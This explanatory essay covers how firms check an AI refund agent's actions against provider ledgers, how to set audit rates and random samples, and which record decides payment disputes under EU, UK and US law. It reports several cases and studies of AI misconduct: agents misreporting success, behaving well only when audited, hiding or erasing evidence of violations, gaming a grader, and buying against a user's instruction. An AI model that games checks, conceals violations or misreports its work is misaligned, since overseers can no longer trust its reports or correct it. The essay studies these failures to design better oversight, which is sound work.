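A daily run suits the ledger, because most late entries will have arrived by the next day. Timed-out refunds need a faster check, because the firm can safely resend a refund only while the provider still recognizes its key, which may be for as little as 30 minutes. The harness should therefore look up each one within minutes and leave only the unresolved ones for the daily run.

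Deadlines for open items should depend on possible harm as well as age. Each firm has to set its own, but the refund agent's might look like this.

| Open item | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data that no task explains | One hour | Suspend the agent |
| Refund with no case | Same day | Stop the account from issuing refunds |
| Refund with an unknown outcome | Before the key expires | Ask the provider in writing |
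| Customer still owed a refund | Next business day | A manager takes over the case |
| Refund dated after midnight | Next day's run | Treat it as missing |

Suppose both requests for case 140 had timed out and the provider's log contained neither. A clerk with an hour left before a deadline might guess, mark the refund "failed" and issue a new one. If an original request then went through, the customer would be paid twice. An "unknown" item should close only when someone finds the refund, or when the provider confirms that it hasn't carried out the request and won't do so later. If the firm gives up, it should mark the item "unknown, written off", with a name and a reason, so that a refund that turns up in a later ledger still has an entry to match.

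Lists of open items also go out of date. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a practitioner's account, describes a project whose notes listed 14 code repositories that still needed converting. A month later, some of them no longer needed the work and new ones had appeared. Before refunding case 31, the firm should search the ledger again, because an employee may already have paid the customer.

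More checks don't help if nobody has time to follow them up. If the software leaves 60 entries open each day and staff can clear 40, the backlog reaches 400 after 20 working days. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes a similar problem in an economic model of a regulator that uses AI to monitor firms, where partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people have to review what the software flags, its false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. A firm with a backlog may gain more from better matching rules than from adding another log.

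### What to sample

Software can match every refund, so there is no reason to sample them. Sampling is for checks that need a person, such as reading the emails the agent sent or judging whether a customer qualified for a refund.

The sample has to come from the list of what should have happened. *What My Checks Missed* takes its title from a case in which an agent moved bookmarks from 474 notes into one table and deleted the notes. The owner counted the deletions, opened four files the agent had kept and compared about eight table rows with their sources. Everything matched. A separate extraction that night found that 196 links were missing, because the agent's script had taken only the first link from each note. No sample of table rows could have revealed the missing links, just as no sample of ledger entries could include cases 31 or 58.

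Small samples also miss rare errors. A random sample of 20 of the firm's 200 cases would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of cases 31, 58 and 112. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, a random sample of 30 sessions has a 45% chance of including a severe case, and a 95% chance requires 149 sessions.

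An agent that can tell which actions someone will check may behave well only in those. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) simulated 500 episodes with a 20% chance of an audit in each. Its constructed agent, which knew when it was being audited, attempted a violation in 79.2% of episodes, but the estimate from the audits was 0%, with an upper limit of 6.1%. In a live test with gpt-4.1-mini, a planted instruction told the model to hold back if it saw an audit notice. The upper limit from the audits was 19.0%, below the true rate of 20.5%. Hiding the notice fixed the estimate. Raising the audit rate doesn't remove this kind of bias. The tests didn't establish that a model would look for such signals without a planted instruction.

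A check made after the action avoids the problem if nobody draws the sample until the agent has finished. The draw also has to be unpredictable from day to day, which rules out checking every Monday or every refund over $100. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit for an agent that games the system.

### Audit rates when the agent can hide evidence

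Random checks can also deter misconduct. In Gans and Holden's economics working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (October 2026), an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action. It also chooses how much effort to spend hiding a violation, for example by rewriting a command history. The developer sets the audits, the penalties and the agent's training objective.

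In standard economic theory, a violation isn't worth committing when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so heavier penalties allow rarer audits. A person's wealth limits the penalty they can pay, but a developer can write a penalty of any size into an agent's training objective. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn before acting which actions will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

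In a simplified form, the audit rate needed to make one way of violating the rules unprofitable is

(gain − cost of hiding) ÷ (chance that an audit still detects the violation × penalty)

The developer needs the highest rate required for any way of hiding a violation. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the agent and the penalty is 1,000.

| Agent's choice | Gain less cost of hiding | Chance that an audit detects it | Audit rate needed |
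|---|---|---|---|
| Hide nothing | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| Spend 2 on partial concealment | 8 | 10% | 8% |
| Spend 2 on erasing the evidence | 8 | 0% | No rate is enough |

Raising the penalty to 10,000 cuts the 8% to 0.8%, but it doesn't deter an agent that can erase the evidence, because that agent never incurs the penalty. The developer has to protect the evidence, raise the cost of erasing it above 10, or reduce the gain from a violation. If the agent got a credit of 9 for stopping and reporting that it couldn't do the task, it would gain only 1 more from a violation than from stopping, which is less than the cost of erasing the evidence.

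More auditing can also lower the share of violators who get caught. Suppose the agent can't erase the evidence and can only hide nothing or spend 2 on partial concealment, and the penalty is only 30. At an audit rate of 5%, the agent does better by hiding nothing, so audits catch 5% of its violations. At 20%, it does better with partial concealment, and audits catch only 2%. A firm that doubles its checks and finds fewer bad refunds can't conclude from this alone that its agent has improved.

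Keeping audits secret in advance matters most when they are rare. If the agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to learn whether an audit was coming, it would violate the rules only when there was no audit, whatever the penalty. In this example, the developer would have to audit at least 90% of actions to remove the gain from doing this.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents expected disqualification if caught, which would take away at most their credit for the task, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than stopping. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and a grader that was fixed in advance and therefore worth the agents' effort to learn about.

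In Hochberg's (2026) model of training, from *Fixed or just hidden?*, a penalty for detected cheating can restore honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating if hidden cheating has a higher net reward than either penalized open cheating or honest work. Withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, doesn't always lead to hidden cheating.

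Both results are theoretical. Gans and Holden assume that the agent understands the odds of an audit and weighs them correctly. They point out that a nominal penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that the agent may lose nothing by hiding if it uses the developer's resources. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* gives the basic idea some experimental support, since stating an audit probability reduced misbehavior in language models. Threats of harm to others, such as layoffs among engineers, had no consistent effect. When the scenario was labeled as an evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less and Claude Opus 4 barely changed.

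A firm that buys its agent from a developer can't add penalties to the training objective, but it can protect the evidence, keep secret which cases it will check, and accept "not refunded, needs a person" as a valid way to close a case. The refund agent can't erase the provider's ledger, so random checks against it can reveal false reports. If the agent can delete messages from the Sent folder and the firm keeps no other copy, the firm should start saving outgoing mail at a gateway before it decides how many emails to sample.

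## Which record settles a dispute

In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, the agent buys it anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them links this charge to that instruction. The order could have come from another session, or the user could have changed their mind in a later message.

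The retailer and the payment service both recorded the purchase, so it happened. The user authorized it only if the order fell within what they had permitted. Who bears the loss depends on contracts and law. A reconciler can supply facts for that decision but can't make it. Zhao likewise accepts that even a full set of records doesn't establish what an approver understood or who is legally responsible.

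### When a customer denies authorizing a payment

Under Article 72 of the EU's Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical breakdown affected it. A record that someone used the customer's card or login doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment. The provider needs supporting evidence to hold the customer responsible for fraud or gross negligence. *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (2023), the UK counterpart, also requires the provider to prove authentication and accurate recording.

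PSD2 handles payments with a stolen card better than payments by an agent, because it treats a payment as authorized if the payer consented in the form agreed with the provider. Suppose the shirt buyer connected a card to the agent weeks earlier, and the card issuer's terms accept a valid access token as consent. The instruction not to buy never reached the issuer, so the issuer can argue that it received consent in the agreed form. The buyer can reply that a token from weeks ago isn't consent to this purchase. Article 72 stops the issuer from relying on the token's use alone, but it doesn't specify what further evidence would be enough.

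Pinsent Masons, a law firm, raises the same difficulty under UK rules. A user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't specifically authorized any payment, so it's unclear which payments count as unauthorized. The firm suggests that regulators could split authorization into stages, starting with whether the user allowed the agent to act within set limits. In a July 2026 consultation, the UK government asked whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026).

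Until such rules exist, the evidence has to cover each part of the payment. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorized the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can show it. Banks already have to keep some of this evidence. The European Banking Authority (2023) advises them to record the authorization of every payment they carry out. If the payment came through a payment initiation service (a company that starts payments from a customer's bank account on request), the bank should also keep evidence of that company's request. An agent's provider might count as such a service, and would then have to prove that its own part of the payment worked properly. PSD2 also forbids these services to change the amount or the payee, which is awkward for an agent whose job is to choose both.

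A second PSD2 rule could help when an agent spends too much. A customer can reclaim an authorized payment that the seller initiated if the authorization didn't specify the exact amount and the charge exceeded what the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to ask and may have to prove both conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. That user might qualify in Europe. The shirt buyer probably wouldn't, because the price was predictable and the buyer objects to the purchase itself.

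### The European rules that will replace PSD2

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation, but neither is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on both on 29 October 2026. When Berryman (2026) checked on 2 November for *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the European Parliament had yet to vote, and its tracker still listed the Council's position as awaited because it adds the position only once the full Parliament has been told of it. The two trackers differed because they record the same event at different times, as a firm's books and its bank statement may at the end of a month.

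The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) published in April gives payment providers more to prove. The customer's provider and the seller's provider each have to monitor transactions for fraud. If the customer's provider can't show the customer that both of them monitored a payment, it has to refund the amount, whether or not the payment was authorized, unless the customer acted fraudulently. But a complete monitoring record would show only that the providers looked for fraud. The shirt purchase could pass every fraud check, since the account, the device and the price all look normal.

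A rule on strong customer authentication is more useful for disputes about agents. It requires the payer to prove who they are in at least two independent ways, such as a password and a phone. For payments ordered remotely, the authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the user approved a $28 payment to that shop on a phone, the provider has good evidence on both points. But payments that a seller initiates without the payer's involvement are exempt. For these, the payer authenticates once, when giving the seller permission to charge, if that permission is set up remotely with the payment provider's involvement. The provider would then have a record of the permission but not of the user approving the shirt.

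Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, lists signature and publication as the steps after the votes. The texts take effect twenty days after publication, and member states then have 21 months to write PSD3 into national law.

### US rules on errors and bank statements

US law has no single counterpart to PSD2. Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit cards, while credit cards have separate rules. Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations, covers cheques.

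| | PSD2, Articles 71 to 73 | Regulation E | UCC 4-406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has to object | Without undue delay, and within 13 months of the payment | Within 60 days after the bank sends the statement | With reasonable promptness, and within a year at most |
| Provider has to act | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects fraud and reports this | Investigate within 10 business days, or within 45 or 90 days if it credits the account in the meantime | No set period for an investigation |
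| Burden of proof | Provider, on authentication and accurate recording | Bank, on authorization | Bank, on the customer's failure to check and the resulting loss |

Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one started by a person other than the consumer, without actual authority, that brings the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. If an agent counted as such a person, the shirt buyer, who gave it the card, would have trouble recovering the money from the bank. But an agent isn't a person, and the definition predates software that can ignore an instruction. If the buyer kept the shirt, the bank could also argue that the buyer had benefited.

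The cheque rule also matters here because it requires customers to examine their bank statements and report forged signatures or altered amounts. If a customer had a reasonable time to do so, up to 30 days, and reported nothing, the bank can generally refuse to cover later forgeries by the same person. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss. The rule doesn't apply to refunds from a card account, but it shows how a firm could lose a dispute by not checking its records. A firm that let its agent issue duplicate refunds for three months, with the provider's ledger available every day, would have a weak case for recovering the later ones from anyone else.

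### What the parties agreed

A contract can settle in advance which record counts. Loan agreements often make the bank's statement of what the customer owes conclusive unless it contains a manifest error, meaning one too obvious to argue about. A payment provider and a firm that runs a refund agent could agree to treat the provider's ledger the same way. They would avoid arguing over every entry, and the ledger is normally the most direct record of which refunds went through. However, the firm would lose a dispute over a real but subtle error in the ledger.

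Such clauses have limits. PSD2 lets a provider and a business customer agree that Article 72 won't apply, but a consumer can't waive that protection. A clause also binds only the parties that signed it. The shirt buyer has one contract with the retailer, another with the card issuer and a third with the agent's provider. If two of these contracts make different records conclusive, neither clause resolves the conflict. Ashfords warns that each company may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract places responsibility on someone else. It recommends that the contracts specify who sets and checks the user's limits, when the agent must stop, who preserves the record of its decisions, and how the companies divide losses.

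Without such terms, the next issue is whether the agent's order bound its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognizes "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of it. Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also promptly report the mistake and return what they received. This would help a shopper who typed 10 shirts instead of 1 into a shop's website, but it doesn't cover a mistake by the shopper's own agent.

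The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, covers that case, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The retailer that sold the shirt saw a valid token and an ordinary order, so it could probably hold the user to the sale. If the order had arrived with a signed limit forbidding purchases, the retailer should have known that the user didn't expect one. Under this rule, a limit protects the user much more if the other party can see it.

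Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's software to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. To decide whether the seller had taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, since the program could only do what it was written to do. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote its choices into the code.

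A firm can't usually shift responsibility to its agent. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice on bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot of the conversation. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, reports that on 24 November an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they hand to agents.

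### Records in court

Under US federal evidence rules, a business can usually submit records that it made at the time and routinely kept. The other side can object that their source or method of preparation makes them untrustworthy. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify in writing, instead of testifying live, that a computer system produces accurate results. Both the provider's ledger and the harness's trace could qualify.

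Admitting a record means only that the court will consider it. A certificate could be honest and the trace still incomplete, as with the harness that saved every call it carried out but dropped the replies it had refused. The signer would be certifying only that the system works as designed. An agent's own explanation is weaker still. Neely argues that it is worth very little in a dispute, where people first want to see who authorized the transaction and within what limits.

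In August 2025 the US federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule probably wouldn't cover a plain list of refunds, but it could cover a model's opinion that a trace has been altered, or a 54% probability that two entries record the same refund. Someone who expects a dispute should therefore keep the matching rules, the thresholds and the sample checked by hand, so that a person can explain and defend the result.

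**Lost logs.** A party that loses a record doesn't automatically lose the case. Zhao treats a claim as undecidable when a log needed to settle it is gone, but a court still has to decide for one side. US federal courts can act when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit but didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and the lost information can't be replaced. They can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. They can presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if it meant to deprive the other side of the information. A firm that accidentally wiped an hour of approvals during a storage migration would normally avoid that presumption. The rule also doesn't cover logs that the firm never kept, so on its own it gives firms little reason to log more.

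**The Horizon cases.** English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the machine had been operating properly. After Parliament removed that requirement, the person disputing the record had to raise any fault, even though that person often knew least about the system.

The Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to detect shortfalls in branches run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for the missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff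 could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

The subpostmasters were comparing a branch's cash with a figure from a system their opponent controlled. They had no second ledger to check it against, and the Post Office had resisted handing over Fujitsu's list of known faults. An agent's operator could put a customer in a similar position by producing its own trace and inviting the customer to prove it wrong. PSD2 instead requires the provider to prove that no breakdown affected the payment. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that a computer was working correctly. A reform limited to criminal trials would leave that presumption in place for a customer suing over a refund.

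### Rules and formats written for agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the gap between the user's instruction and the charge. According to Luitel, it creates records that can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. In a dispute over the shirt, the parties could compare the order with those limits. AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them. A buyer who disputes a charge after ten months may find that the record they need no longer exists.

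Luitel would go further and have the agent's provider turn the user's request into limits that other companies' software can enforce. For the shirt, the limits would be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no giving another agent the power to buy. The user approves these limits before the agent starts, and the retailer checks them at checkout. Keeping the user's original words also matters because the translation can be wrong. If the approved limits allowed a purchase that the user's words forbade, the retailer did nothing wrong and the dispute is between the user and the agent's provider.

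Checking a limit outside the model also produces better evidence. Neely describes a demonstration of ServiceNow's AI Passport in which an agent was allowed to issue refunds of less than $25. An $18 refund went through, and the system stopped a $40 one. The firm has a record of the limit being applied that doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the limit.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it went to the commerce committee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the bill would mainly require agents to follow users' instructions, keep auditable records in real time and avoid foreseeable harm, and no contract could waive these duties. Their providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them from the register. Agents would enter large platforms through a separate interface instead of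 posing as the user in a browser. This could help a shop record which orders came from agents.

The June discussion draft from the U.S. Senate would require agents to give the user the records on request, except for any the user had told the agent to delete. A user could destroy the best evidence about a purchase and then dispute the purchase. The draft doesn't give the retailer the same right to see the records. It covers only agents dealing with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers, so a purchase from a small shop's own website would fall outside it. Buying the shirt from a large platform would break the agent's duty to act consistently with the user's directions.

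That breach wouldn't by itself get the user's money back. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent legally binds its user, or how to divide losses when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. Luitel adds that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final outcome across different companies' systems. The bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or write standards for auditable records. NIST's first project on agent identity, proposed in February, excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, and a shopping agent is usually such an agent to a shop.

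Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The requirement usually would not cover an agent that only shops or issues refunds, but it probably would cover one that decides who gets a loan.

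For the systems it covers, the duty makes it more likely that a log exists, but Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't settle which log decides a given claim. A company could meet the duty with a trace that its own harness writes. The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law requires longer, while an EU customer may dispute a payment for up to 13 months. A company that kept its logs only for the minimum could delete the evidence seven months before the customer's deadline.

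### Which record should govern

The counterparty's record is usually the best evidence of whether a refund went out, because neither the agent nor its operator can change it. But counterparties can have an interest in the outcome too. The shop that sold the shirt wants to keep the sale, and the Post Office was relying on its own system. Even an accurate ledger doesn't show what the user allowed the agent to do.

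An operator may prefer a gateway's log because it can record what the agent tried to do at every service it used, including calls that a policy blocked. If the gateway also enforces the user's limits, one log contains both the rule and the attempt. This works well for a firm checking its own agent, but much less well in a dispute with a customer, who has no reason to trust a log that the operator could edit.

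Supporters of jointly signed records want the agent's side and the counterparty to sign one account of the request, the limits and the result. Neither could later change its version unnoticed, and the shop couldn't deny receiving a limit it had signed for. This makes a joint record better evidence of authorization than any record one company writes alone. But both sides have to adopt the same format before anything goes wrong, and services had little reason to issue even the simpler receipts described earlier. Signing also doesn't correct a limit that the agent's provider translated wrongly. Neely thinks these records aren't worth using for an agent that books meetings, but would require them when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer.

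The remaining position puts the burden of proof on whoever could most easily have kept better evidence, rather than favoring a particular record. This is roughly how PSD2 and its planned successor treat payment providers. It gives companies a reason to keep good logs before any dispute, and customers without access to the systems don't lose for lack of proof. Ashfords objects that holding the provider responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic, although making users pay for everything technically permitted would make agents hard to trust. Heavy logging also creates a privacy risk, because decision logs can reveal a customer's spending habits or financial trouble. The rule also needs an exception for customers who delete the records themselves.

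These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first three concern evidence and the last concerns what to do when there isn't enough. The counterparty's record is usually the best evidence that an action happened, and a limit that the counterparty received and signed for is the best evidence of what the user allowed. If nobody has a signed limit, someone still has to bear the burden.

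The agent's provider should be responsible for the shirt purchase. It had the instruction not to buy, ran the software that placed the order, and could have blocked the checkout. The retailer saw a valid token and the card issuer saw an ordinary charge, so neither could have known about the limit. This would change if the provider had sent the retailer a signed limit that the retailer ignored, or if the provider could produce a later message from the user telling the agent to go ahead.
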